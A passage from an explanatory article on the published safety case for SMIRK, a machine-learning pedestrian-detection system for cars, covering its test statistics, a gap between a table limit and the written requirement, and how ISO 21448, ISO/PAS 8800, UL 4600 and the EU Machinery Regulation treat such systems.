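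The last limit in the table, 3%, is looser than the researchers' written requirement. Under that requirement, 99% of five-image runs must have no more than one miss, so at most 1% can fail. The measured 2.3% is within the table's limit but fails the written requirement. Anyone can find a discrepancy like this because Borg and colleagues published the whole safety case. It would be much harder to find in a company's private one.

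The researchers also tested the complete system in 25 scripted scenes with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Even if the scenes had been a random sample of real encounters, 25 successes out of 25 would be compatible with SMIRK failing to brake in up to 11% of encounters.

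In this safety case, the autoencoder supports one claim, that the car will rarely brake for something that isn't a pedestrian. The evidence is that the system correctly ignored all the simple shapes in the test, such as cubes and pyramids. To show that the car will notice every pedestrian it has trouble recognising, the case relies partly on the driver and not on the autoencoder, so engineers couldn't reuse the argument for a robot that works alone.

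### What standards and laws require

SMIRK's developers followed a draft of ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles whose final version was published in 2022. It covers dangers from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a detector that fails in fog. According to Borg and colleagues, a company first tests its system in the dangerous situations it knows about. It then searches for unknown ones, estimates how likely the vehicle is to meet those that remain, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard thus requires an estimate of the kind of number this section began with, but leaves it to the company to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

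ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products. It requires a company to make a safety case and keep measuring safety once the product is in use. It sets no numerical pass mark, so the company still has to choose and defend its own limit on missed alarms.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to apply from January 2027, covers machines such as warehouse robots, but not ordinary road cars. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. A robot that keeps learning at work seems to fit this description, but it is less clear whether a classifier that stays fixed after delivery does.

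The regulation also requires a record of data about safety-related decisions for self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy, and the manufacturer must keep this record for a year. Investigators could use the record to reconstruct a missed alarm after an accident. To find a missed alarm that caused no accident, they would still need a second sensor or a person to show that the robot's decision was wrong.
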